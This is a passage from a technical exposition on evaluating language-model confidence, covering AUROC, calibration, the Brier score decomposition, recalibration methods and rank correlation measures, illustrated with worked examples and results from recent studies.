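Halving the confidences in the earlier ten-answer example turns overconfidence into underconfidence but leaves the AUROC at 0.6875. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that raising all confidences by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC either. This is true only if no confidence reaches 100%. In the example, adding 0.10 to each confidence and capping the results at 1 gives the answers at 0.90 and 0.95 the same confidence, which raises the AUROC to 0.729.

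*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites three studies from 2025 that found only a weak correlation between calibration and discrimination for many confidence scores.

### The AUROC of a perfectly calibrated model

A perfectly calibrated model usually has an AUROC below 1, because some of its high-confidence answers must be wrong. One in ten of the answers it gives 90% confidence must be wrong, and those rank above any correct answers it gives 50% confidence.

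Suppose a calibrated model gives 200 answers, half at 90% and half at 50%. At 90% it has 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and at 50% it has 50 of each. That makes 140 correct answers, 60 wrong ones and 8,400 pairs:

- In 90 × 50 = 4,500 pairs, the correct answer has the higher confidence.
- In 90 × 10 + 50 × 50 = 3,400 pairs, the two are tied.
- In 50 × 10 = 500 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence.

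The AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or about 0.74, and no recalibration could improve it because the model is already calibrated.

*Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) works out the continuous case for medical models that predict a patient's risk. The same mathematics applies to a language model's answers. Let f(c) be the density of the model's confidences and p the overall fraction of answers that are correct. If the model is calibrated, a fraction c of the answers at confidence c is correct, so the correct answers have density c f(c)/p and the wrong ones have density (1 − c) f(c)/(1 − p).

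If the confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p is ½ and the two densities are 2c and 2(1 − c). The share of correct answers with confidence above c is 1 − c². Averaging this share over the wrong answers gives

$$A = \int_0^1 2(1-c)\,(1-c^2)\,dc = 2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

A short argument covers every calibrated model. Draw two answers at random, with confidences C and C′, where C is the higher. The chance that the more confident answer is right and the other wrong is C(1 − C′). The chance of the opposite is C′(1 − C). The difference between these chances is simply C − C′. Two random answers form a mixed pair, one right and one wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p). Among mixed pairs, the share in the right order minus the share in the wrong order equals 2A − 1, so

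$$2A - 1 = \frac{E\,|C - C'|}{2p(1-p)}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E\,|C - C'|}{4p(1-p)}.$$

E|C − C′| is the average gap between the confidences of two random answers, which is a measure of spread. It is 1/3 for confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 0.2 for the model with two levels. With these values, the formula reproduces both AUROCs. In a calibrated model, p is also the mean confidence, so the distribution of the confidences alone determines the AUROC.

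The same spread of confidences gives a higher AUROC when accuracy is close to 0 or 1. Stern compares two calibrated models whose predictions each cover a range of two percentage points. With risks spread evenly from 0 to 2%, the AUROC is 0.668, but with risks spread evenly from 49% to 51%, it is 0.507. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a model with confidences spread evenly from 98% to 100% would also have an AUROC of 0.668. Stern suggests interpreting the AUROC as a measure of dispersion when comparing risk models.

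A calibrated model has an AUROC of 1 only if all its confidences are 0 or 1, so an AUROC below 1 is not a sign of miscalibration. A model with an AUROC of 1 and some confidences strictly between 0 and 1 is miscalibrated. An example is the model that gives 0.9 to its correct answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones.

With a narrow spread, filtering out errors can still mean discarding many correct answers. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Perfect calibration would accurately show the user how doubtful each answer is without making any answer less doubtful.

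### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, and Murphy showed how to separate them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Weather forecasters have long used this method, and it works the same way for a language model's answers.

Group the answers by stated confidence. Let c_k be the confidence in group k, q_k the accuracy in that group, w_k the group's share of all answers, and p the overall accuracy. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a compact derivation. A fraction q_k of the group is correct, with a squared error of (1 − c_k)², and the rest is wrong, with a squared error of c_k². The group's average can be rearranged as

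$$q_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-q_k)c_k^2 = (c_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

The term (c_k − q_k)² is the price of miscalibration. The other term would remain even if the model stated the group's true accuracy. Averaged over groups, q_k(1 − q_k) equals p(1 − p) minus the variance of the group accuracies, which gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - p)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

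Despite its name, *reliability* measures error, so lower is better. *Resolution* is high when accuracy varies a lot between confidence levels. *Uncertainty* depends only on accuracy and is greatest when half the answers are right.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets the terms as differences between Brier scores. Reliability is the improvement from replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy of its group. Resolution is the improvement from using those corrected confidences instead of a constant confidence of p.

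For the ten-answer example, reliability is 0.134, resolution is 0.123 and uncertainty is 0.24, which gives the Brier score of 0.251 found earlier. Halving the confidences raises reliability to 0.141 but doesn't change the other two terms, because the same answers are grouped together. The resolution is inflated because three of the six groups hold a single answer, so their accuracies can only be 0 or 1.

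With real data, researchers usually sort the confidences into bins, which makes the identity only approximate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used ten bins and found that, for verbalised confidence, the identity's result differed from the actual Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 because confidences varied within each bin. Prati and Johari's *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) also states the identity for isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy and needs no bins.

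### How AUROC resembles resolution

Resolution is the part of the Brier score closest to AUROC. Both ignore the scale of the confidences, and both are at their no-information value when confidence is constant. For a calibrated model, resolution is the variance of the confidences, which can also be written with pairs:

$$\text{resolution} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,(C - C')^2.$$

AUROC depends on the average gap between two confidences, while resolution depends on the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. The two measures can therefore rank models differently. Suppose two calibrated models are each right half the time. The first gives half its answers a confidence of 0.3 and half 0.7. The second gives 10% of its answers a confidence of 0, 10% a confidence of 1, and the rest 0.5. The first has the higher AUROC (0.70 against 0.68), but the second has the higher resolution (0.05 against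 0.04) and the better Brier score.

Resolution also doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with correct or wrong answers. If a model gives 0.8 confidence to all its correct answers and 0.9 to all its wrong ones, its AUROC is 0, the worst possible. At 50% accuracy, its resolution is 0.25, the highest possible, because the two confidence levels still separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly.

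The base rate also limits resolution, which can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. At the 96.36% accuracy that Xie and colleagues measured on GSM8K, resolution can't exceed 0.035, however well confidence picks out the errors, while AUROC can still reach 1.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used the decomposition to find out what a good ECE did not show. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and maths problems. To measure verbalised confidence, they had the model choose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and mapped each label to a fixed probability. They also measured agreement among ten samples and trained a probe to predict whether sampled answers would disagree. All three signals were available for 842 test questions,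 of which the models got 28% right.

| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Sample agreement | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Verbalised confidence ranked first on ECE and sample agreement last, but the Brier score reversed that order. Sample agreement had about twice the resolution of verbalised confidence, which more than made up for its worse calibration. Verbalised confidence had a low ECE partly because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never exceeded 0.50 after calibration. A constant confidence equal to the base rate, 28%, would have had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.202.

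These are small models, and their verbalised confidence depended heavily on the format of the request. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. The numbers and the labels had a rank correlation of only 0.126.

One confidence measure can be better than another on both calibration and resolution, so the two don't always trade off. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared a probe with verbalised confidence in reasoning models from two families. The probe was better calibrated, with a reliability term close to zero, and had higher resolution.

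### Evidence that the two come apart

Plaut and colleagues ran the broadest comparison across models. The 2025 version of their paper, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, covers 15 models fine-tuned for chat, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama, Falcon and Yi. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets, each in two phrasings, totaling 642,210 prompts. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. Plaut and colleagues computed calibration error and AUROC separately for each dataset, then averaged the results so that larger datasets would not dominate.

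Most of the models were badly overconfident, assigning their answers probabilities above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models had higher AUROCs (p < 0.001), but they were not better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07 (p = 0.81).

The finding about AUROC is better supported than the one about calibration. With only 15 models, a correlation of −0.07 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.56 to 0.46, so the data can't rule out a moderate relation in either direction. The Llama models are more informative. The 3.1 versions had much lower calibration error than the 3.0 versions at nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that calibration depends on details of training that have little effect on accuracy.

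In an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, Plaut and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Falcon 7B answered 29.1% of the questions correctly and had an average AUROC of 0.518, while GPT-4 Turbo answered 86.6% correctly and had an average AUROC of 0.855. There were clear exceptions, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which was more accurate than Llama 3 8B (69.0% against 58.6%) but had a lower AUROC (0.616 against 0.712).

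Plaut and colleagues expect ranking to improve as chat models become more capable, but they expect calibration to stay the same unless fine-tuning methods change. They also conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty without erasing it, since Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration in models before fine-tuning. However, the two studies tested different models, and Plaut and colleagues couldn't get many of the untuned models to answer in the required format. They also left out the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because OpenAI did not make their probabilities available.

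Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found the same gap between ranking and calibration. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them in words. Here, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle saw the activations but not the text, and had to name the word. Because the secret words were known, the researchers could grade its answers without a human or another model to judge them.

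The researchers tested four oracles with 6,000 samples for each method. The table compares the probability of the answer word with agreement among 20 sampled answers.

| Oracle | ECE, answer probability | AUROC, answer probability | ECE, sample agreement | AUROC, sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.840 | 0.057 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.131 | 0.835 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.037 | 0.666 | 0.177 | 0.724 |
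| Gemma-3-27B | 0.151 | 0.905 | 0.134 | 0.887 |

For answer probability, Gemma-2-9B was the best calibrated oracle but ranked answers worst. Its AUROC was 0.666, compared with 0.840 for Qwen3-8B, which had an ECE about seven times as high. On Qwen3-8B, the two signals ranked answers almost equally well, though one had more than four times the ECE of the other. The bootstrap standard errors are at most 0.008, so sampling error is unlikely to explain these gaps.

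On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.75 improved the calibration of sample agreement, cutting its ECE from 0.327 to 0.097, but worsened its ranking, lowering its AUROC from 0.864 to 0.801. Sampling temperature can affect the ranking because it changes which answers the oracle produces, unlike the temperature that rescales a finished score.

Verbalised confidence did badly on both AUROC and ECE. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, but its accuracy was 21.7%. Its AUROC was 0.500 and its ECE was 0.783, the difference between 100% confidence and 21.7% accuracy.

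*The Confidence Paradox* (Li, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over many steps, whereas most language models write one token after another. It measured confidence as the average probability of the output tokens. On GSM8K, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B had an ECE of 31.2% and an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 11.7% and 0.611 for Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model of similar size. The difference in AUROC was 0.215 (95% confidence interval 0.170 to 0.259).

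LLaDA ranked its answers well only on certain kinds of question. On TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.533, barely above chance, compared with 0.850 for Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaDA's confidence reflects whether an answer is internally consistent. In one example, changing the result of a sum from 68 to 72 lowered its confidence by 28 points, but changing Yale's location from New Haven to Boston lowered it by only 3.4. They offer this as a description and do not claim to have found the cause.

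### What rescaling can repair

People often respond to evidence of miscalibration by saying that the problem is easy to fix. An engineer can use a set of graded answers to fit a function that maps raw confidences to better-calibrated ones. Writing about weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert use Murphy's terms to explain that statistical correction can always improve reliability but can't improve resolution.

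Li and colleagues fitted a single temperature on 30% of the GSM8K questions and measured the result on the other 70%. LLaDA's ECE fell from 31.0% to 12.1%, and its AUROC stayed at 0.826. For Qwen2.5-7B, the conventional model, ECE fell from 11.7% to 2.3% and AUROC stayed at 0.622. After rescaling, Qwen was very well calibrated but still much worse than LLaDA at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

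Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other. LLaDA correctly answered only 15.6% of the competition problems in MATH-500. If all its confidences were above 50%, no temperature could bring its ECE below about 34%. A calibrator that also adds a constant to the log-odds, such as Platt scaling, can move confidences across 50% and so bring the ECE lower.

More flexible methods may change the ranking. Li and colleagues also sorted answers into groups by confidence and fitted a temperature for each group, which reduced LLaDA's ECE further, to 10.1%. Separate temperatures can reverse the order of answers on either side of a group boundary. For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.89 and a temperature of 1 stays at 0.89, while one with a confidence of 0.91 and a temperature of 2 drops to 0.76. The effect on AUROC was tiny for LLaDA-8B. For another version of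 the model, tested on 200 questions, AUROC fell from 0.839 to 0.809 and ECE was slightly worse than with a single temperature.

Torrielli and colleagues fitted several kinds of calibrator on a random half of their data. Nearly every confidence signal ended up with a low ECE, including some that had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Because a calibrator is fitted to the grades, it could map Gemma-2-9B's constant "100" to 21.7% and reach an ECE near zero, even though a constant signal carries no information. A low ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence about the original signal. Torrielli and colleagues conclude that AUROC is the metric that distinguishes the methods once labels are available.

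The repair depends on having graded answers that resemble the ones the model will give in use. Suppose the calibrated model with half its answers at 90% and half at 50% moves to harder questions, where it gives three times as many wrong answers at each confidence level and the same number of correct ones. At 90% it now has 90 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, an accuracy of 75%. At 50% it has 50 correct and 150 wrong, an accuracy of 25%. Its ECE has risen from 0 to about 0.21, although its AUROC is still 0.74. In practice, a change in the questions can also alter the ranking, as when Kadavath and colleagues applied their trivia-trained classifier to a missing-word task. Li and colleagues found that a correction fitted at one level of difficulty did not always carry over to another, and they recommend fitting it for the domain of use.

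Sometimes a few labels are enough. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled secret words to choose a good sampling temperature. Plaut and colleagues used 20 graded questions to pick a threshold below which a model should abstain, which substantially improved scores when wrong answers lost one or two points. With a calibrated model, a user could set the threshold without any labels. To keep the risk of error on any answer below 5%, they would accept only answers with confidence above 95%.

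Training can change a model's confidences and how they rank its answers. In CALIBER, a model states one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. Training rewards the first for matching the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the second for matching the grade of that particular answer. Both rewards use squared error, as in the Brier score, so they encourage resolution as well as reliability. Finlay and colleagues report that, for a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, CALIBER had the best AUROC and an ECE 52.5% lower than the best single-confidence method. It also had the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA, two sets of questions unlike those in training. CALIBER still needs questions whose answers a program can check.

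Some users have no labels, so they can't fit a calibrator. Torrielli and colleagues consider an auditor who is looking for a hidden objective in a model without knowing what it is or having any examples of it. The auditor can still check the most confident answers by hand first. Answer probability and sample agreement can both rank the answers without labels, and their AUROCs were above 0.66 on all four oracles.

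## How does AUROC relate to the usual correlation coefficients?

Many papers on model confidence report a correlation coefficient alongside AUROC or instead of it. These coefficients run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association, but their relation to AUROC varies. Somers' D is AUROC rescaled to this range, so each can be calculated exactly from the other. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho depend on the model's accuracy as well as AUROC. The point-biserial correlation also depends on the size of the gaps between confidences, so it can't be calculated from AUROC and accuracy alone. Converting AUROC to the latent correlation requires assuming normality.

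### Somers' D and gamma

Take every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. Let W be the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, L the share in which the wrong answer does, and T the share of ties. AUROC counts a tie as half, and Somers' D subtracts the second share from the first:

$$A = W + \tfrac{1}{2}T, \qquad D = W - L.$$

The three shares add up to 1, so L = 1 − W − T. Substituting this gives

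$$D = 2W + T - 1 = 2A - 1, \qquad A = \frac{D+1}{2}.$$

In the ten-answer example, 15 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, 6 are in the wrong order and 3 are ties. Somers' D is therefore (15 − 6)/24 = 0.375, and the AUROC is (1 + 0.375)/2 = 0.6875, as before.

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma drops the ties:

$$\gamma = \frac{W - L}{W + L} = \frac{D}{1 - T}.$$

For the ten answers, gamma is 9/21, or about 0.43. It equals D when there are no ties, and is otherwise further from zero.

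Gamma and Somers' D can differ greatly when a model uses only a few confidence levels. Suppose a model gives ten correct and ten wrong answers, all with 100% confidence except one wrong answer, which gets 50%. Of the 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, 90 are ties and the other 10 are in the right order. Gamma is 1, the highest possible value, although only one of the ten wrong answers got lower confidence. Somers' D is 0.10 and the AUROC is 0.55, which better reflect how weakly the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

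*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both gamma and type 2 AUROC. The models in its second experiment rated their confidence in whole numbers and used the scale unevenly. One Llama 4 model never gave a rating of 6 in 12,000 trials. The main finding, that feedback reversed the association between confidence and accuracy, held under both measures. The analysis of gamma covered only the 2,183 simulations in which it could be computed. Gamma is undefined when every pair is tied, whereas AUROC is then 0.5.

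### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Kendall's tau uses all pairs of answers, including pairs where both are correct or both are wrong, which have no right order. For two random answers, the probability that one is correct and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. The share of all pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order is therefore 2p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the AUROC.

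The usual version, tau-b, corrects for ties. It divides this difference by the square root of the product of two shares: the pairs that differ in confidence and the pairs that differ in grade. If no two confidences are equal, the first share is 1 and the second is 2p(1 − p), so

$$\tau_b = \frac{2p(1-p)(2A-1)}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)}} = (2A-1)\sqrt{2p(1-p)}.$$

Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation between ranks. Let p be the accuracy and A the AUROC. If we rank all the answers by confidence and express each rank as a fraction from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), a random correct answer outranks, on average, half of the correct answers and a share A of the wrong ones, so its average rank is p/2 + (1 − p)A. Similarly, the average rank of a wrong answer is (1 − p)/2 + p(1 − A). The difference between the two averages is A − ½, whatever the accuracy.

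Pearson's correlation between any score and a 0/1 grade is the difference between the two group averages, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)) and divided by the standard deviation of the score. Fractional ranks without ties are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation of 1/√12. Hence

$$\rho = \left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{12\,p(1-p)} = (2A-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

Both formulas assume many answers and no ties. The ten-answer example meets neither condition, but the formulas still come fairly close. They give 0.32 for rho and 0.26 for tau-b, while the actual values are 0.33 and 0.29.

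The same AUROC gives very different correlations at different accuracies:

| AUROC | Rho at 50% accuracy | Rho at 80% | Rho at 95% | Tau-b at 50% accuracy | Tau-b at 80% | Tau-b at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

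A model with an AUROC of 0.90 and 95% accuracy has a lower Spearman correlation than one with an AUROC of 0.70 and 50% accuracy. Xie and colleagues reported that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.787 on GSM8K and 0.859 on TriviaQA. If no two answers had the same confidence, the Spearman correlations would be about 0.19 and 0.55. The correlation on TriviaQA is about three times as high mostly because the model got many more of those questions wrong.

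In the bottom row of the table, both coefficients are below 1 even though discrimination is perfect. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2026) traces this to the symmetry of rho and tau-b, which have the same value whichever variable comes first. With perfect discrimination, an answer's confidence determines its 0/1 grade, but the grade doesn't determine the confidence, since a correct answer could have a confidence of 0.85 or 0.95. The paper shows that no symmetric coefficient can reach 1 in every case where one variable fully determines the order of the other. Somers' D can, because it treats confidence as the predictor and the grade as the outcome.

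The one exception to these ceilings is a model that gives all its correct answers one confidence and all its wrong answers a lower one. Confidence and grade then determine each other, so rho and tau-b both equal 1. Rounding a model's confidences can therefore raise its correlation without improving its ranking.

### The point-biserial correlation

The point-biserial correlation is Pearson's correlation between the confidences themselves and the grades. With m₁ and m₀ for the mean confidence of correct and wrong answers, and s for the standard deviation of all the confidences, it is

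$$r_{pb} = \frac{(m_1 - m_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s}.$$

In the ten-answer example, mean confidence is 0.85 for correct answers and 0.7375 for incorrect ones, and the standard deviation of confidence is 0.151, which gives a correlation of about 0.37. This is close to Somers' D (0.375) only by coincidence.

Halving every confidence halves both the difference between the means and the standard deviation, so the correlation stays the same. A non-linear change stretches some gaps more than others. Converting the ten confidences to log-odds widens the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 relative to the gap between 0.50 and 0.60. The answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.6875, but the point-biserial correlation falls to 0.34. Lowering the smallest confidence from 0.50 to 0.05 also preserves the order but raises the correlation to 0.42, because that answer is wrong and now lies far below the rest.

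The choice of scale for confidence is often arbitrary. A researcher can use the probability of an answer or the logarithm of that probability. The AUROC is the same for both, but the point-biserial correlation usually differs. If one signal has a higher point-biserial correlation than another, it may rank the answers better, or its values may have a more favourable spread.

### Answers that are partly correct

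AUROC requires each answer to be graded 0 or 1, but many answers are partly correct. A summary may include four of six required facts, or an answer may name the right person and the wrong year. Researchers often choose a cut-off and count answers that score above it as correct, and the AUROC can depend heavily on that choice.

Suppose a model gives four answers. Two are fully correct, with confidences 0.9 and 0.6. One is half right, with confidence 0.7, and one is wrong, with confidence 0.5. The AUROC is 0.75 if the half-right answer counts as wrong and 1 if it counts as correct.

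The **C index** (concordance index), which comes from medical research on survival times, avoids the cut-off. It is the fraction of pairs of answers with different grades in which the better answer has the higher confidence, counting ties in confidence as half. The four answers form five such pairs, and only one is in the wrong order, because the correct answer has confidence 0.6 and the half-right answer has 0.7. The C index is therefore 4/5 = 0.80. With only two grades, the C index is the AUROC. If neither the confidences nor the grades have ties, it equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau. Walz and colleagues give the general relation C = (D + 1)/2, where D is Somers' D.

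They introduce the **coefficient of monotone association** (CMA), which has the same link to Spearman's ρ. CMA uses the same pairs as the C index but weights each pair by the difference between its grades' ranks. Sorted from worst to best, the four grades have ranks 1, 2, 3.5 and 3.5, where the two correct answers share an average rank. The weight is 2.5 for a correct and a wrong answer, 1.5 for a correct and a half-right answer, and 1 for a half-right and a wrong answer. The weights of the five pairs add up to 9, and the one pair in the wrong order has a weight of 1.5, so CMA is 7.5/9 = 0.83. With two grades, every pair has the same weight and CMA is again the AUROC. Without ties, CMA equals (ρ + 1)/2.

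When the grade is continuous, CMA is also a weighted average of AUROCs over every possible cut-off:

$$\text{CMA} = 6\int_0^1 \alpha(1-\alpha)\,A_\alpha\,d\alpha.$$

Here A_α is the AUROC when the lowest-graded fraction α of the answers are counted as wrong and the rest as correct. The weight is greatest for a cut-off in the middle and falls to zero at the extremes.

Walz and colleagues slightly prefer CMA to the C index because it depends less on how many grade levels the grader uses. Both measures use only the order of the grades, so scoring every half-right answer 0.3 instead of 0.7 changes neither of them.

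### CMA applied to language models

Walz and colleagues tested CMA on data Huang and colleagues collected in 2024. The answers came from Llama-2-7b, its chat version and GPT-3.5. The questions were 3,600 real search queries from NQ-open, 11,322 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and 10,570 reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD.

Each answer had five uncertainty scores: negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gave the answer's tokens low probability; semantic entropy; and three measures of how much the sampled answers differ from each other (eccentricity, degree and eigenvalue). Each answer also had four automatic grades, which compare its text with a reference answer. ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 measure overlap in wording, METEOR also allows for word variants, and BERTScore compares the texts using a language model's internal representations. Walz and colleagues reversed the sign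 of the uncertainty scores, so values above 0.5 mean that more certain answers tend to have better grades.

The combinations of model, dataset, uncertainty score and grading score produced 180 values of CMA. The table gives those for ROUGE-L.

| Model | Questions | Eccentricity | Degree | Eigenvalue | Neg. log-likelihood | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | NQ-open | 0.530 | 0.656 | 0.649 | 0.528 | 0.578 |
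| Llama-2-7b | SQuAD | 0.497 | 0.453 | 0.452 | 0.426 | 0.455 |
| Llama-2-7b | TriviaQA | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.547 | 0.672 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | NQ-open | 0.620 | 0.677 | 0.680 | 0.554 | 0.680 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | SQuAD | 0.475 | 0.423 | 0.429 | 0.559 | 0.513 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | TriviaQA | 0.721 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.750 | 0.777 |
| GPT-3.5 | NQ-open | 0.689 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.739 | 0.752 |
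| GPT-3.5 | SQuAD | 0.549 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.791 |

On NQ-open and TriviaQA, all 120 values were above 0.5. No uncertainty score was best for every model and dataset. Degree was best for Llama-2-7b on both datasets, and semantic entropy was best for the other two models on TriviaQA.

On SQuAD, many of the CMA values for the Llama models were below 0.5, so answers the models were more certain of tended to get worse grades. Walz and colleagues suggest that reading comprehension makes a model uncertain about the exact wording of a response as well as about the facts. They also consider the results somewhat robust to the choice of grading score. The two ROUGE scores do give nearly identical results, but for Llama-2-7b on SQuAD, all five uncertainty scores had CMA values below 0.5 with ROUGE-L and above 0.5 with BERTScore.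 For the negative log-likelihood, CMA was 0.411 with METEOR and 0.605 with BERTScore on the same answers and uncertainties, so although CMA needs no cut-off, it still depends on reliable grades.

Walz and colleagues also provide significance tests, which extend the standard test for comparing two AUROCs on the same cases. They report that every value above 0.500 in their results was significantly better than chance at the 1% level, including a value of 0.504, which is too close to chance to be useful in practice. Tests using the C index gave essentially the same results.

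Huang and colleagues proposed a different measure for these data, the rank calibration error, which checks whether higher confidence goes with higher expected quality. Walz and colleagues found it only loosely related to CMA. They consider CMA easier to interpret because a CMA of 0.5 always means chance and because CMA becomes the familiar AUROC when grades are 0 or 1. The three language models are old, so the case study is better evidence about the measures than about current systems.

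### Correlations in recent papers

Papers on model confidence often correlate confidence with something other than correctness. The correlations below therefore measure different relationships, even when they use the same coefficient.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) correlates language models' stated confidence with 0/1 correctness. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 wrote short answers to an exam question about happiness. Six models tried to match each answer to its writer's age and gender, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows mean confidence and accuracy when the models saw the answers without context, and the point-biserial correlation over four versions of the prompt.

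| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.67 | 0.94 | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.76 | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.64 | 0.63 | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.35 | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.86 | 0.25 | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.88 | 0.23 | +0.015 |

The correlations look small partly because mean confidence differs little between correct and wrong answers. GPT-4o's correlation of −0.273 corresponds to a mean confidence about 4.6 percentage points higher on wrong answers than on correct ones. Lee treats the correlations for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 as indistinguishable from zero. The study has hundreds of responses per model but only three texts, and the grades within a session depend on each other because each label could be used only once. A model that is always too sure about one text would produce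 a negative correlation here, so the results may not apply to other tasks.

A narrow range of confidences doesn't by itself limit a correlation. The earlier model that gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has a point-biserial correlation of 1. Lee also argues that DeepSeek V4 couldn't have shown a strong correlation because its confidences varied by only about 5 points, but that range alone doesn't rule one out. Rounding can limit a correlation, since a model that repeats the same few numbers can't express finer distinctions.

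Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, replace the 0/1 grade with the probability the model assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. They compute Pearson's correlation between this probability and the confidence the model expresses before answering. Across ten models and five datasets, the average correlation was 0.04 for verbalised confidence before training and 0.73 after training the models and a probe to predict the probability. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the confidence measure also changed from words to a probe.

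They then correlated the trained confidence with *output consistency*, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with the probability of the correct option but 0.94 with consistency. Confidence was often high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic the order reversed, with a correlation of 0.99 for the probability of the correct option and 0.84 for consistency. Without the comparison with consistency, the correlation of 0.81 would have looked like good evidence that the model could predict its own accuracy.

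*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha et al., 2026) reports both AUROC and Spearman's rho. The AUROC compares the model's stated uncertainty with the correctness of its answers, while rho compares it with a target computed from the variation among sampled answers. Training the model to reproduce that target gave a higher rho than training on correctness with a Brier-score reward (0.67 against 0.52), but a slightly lower AUROC (0.815 against 0.834). It also gave a lower ECE (7.2% against 15.7%).

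Other papers correlate two measures of confidence with each other. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) computed Spearman's correlation between verbalised confidence and token probability in machine translation. For Llama3-70B and Aya23, the two kinds of measure had little or no correlation but performed about equally well, so two signals can be similarly useful and still disagree about which answers are doubtful. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence stated as numbers with confidence stated as labels. They found a Spearman correlation of 0.126, far below the 0.60 they had set in advance as the minimum for a stable signal.

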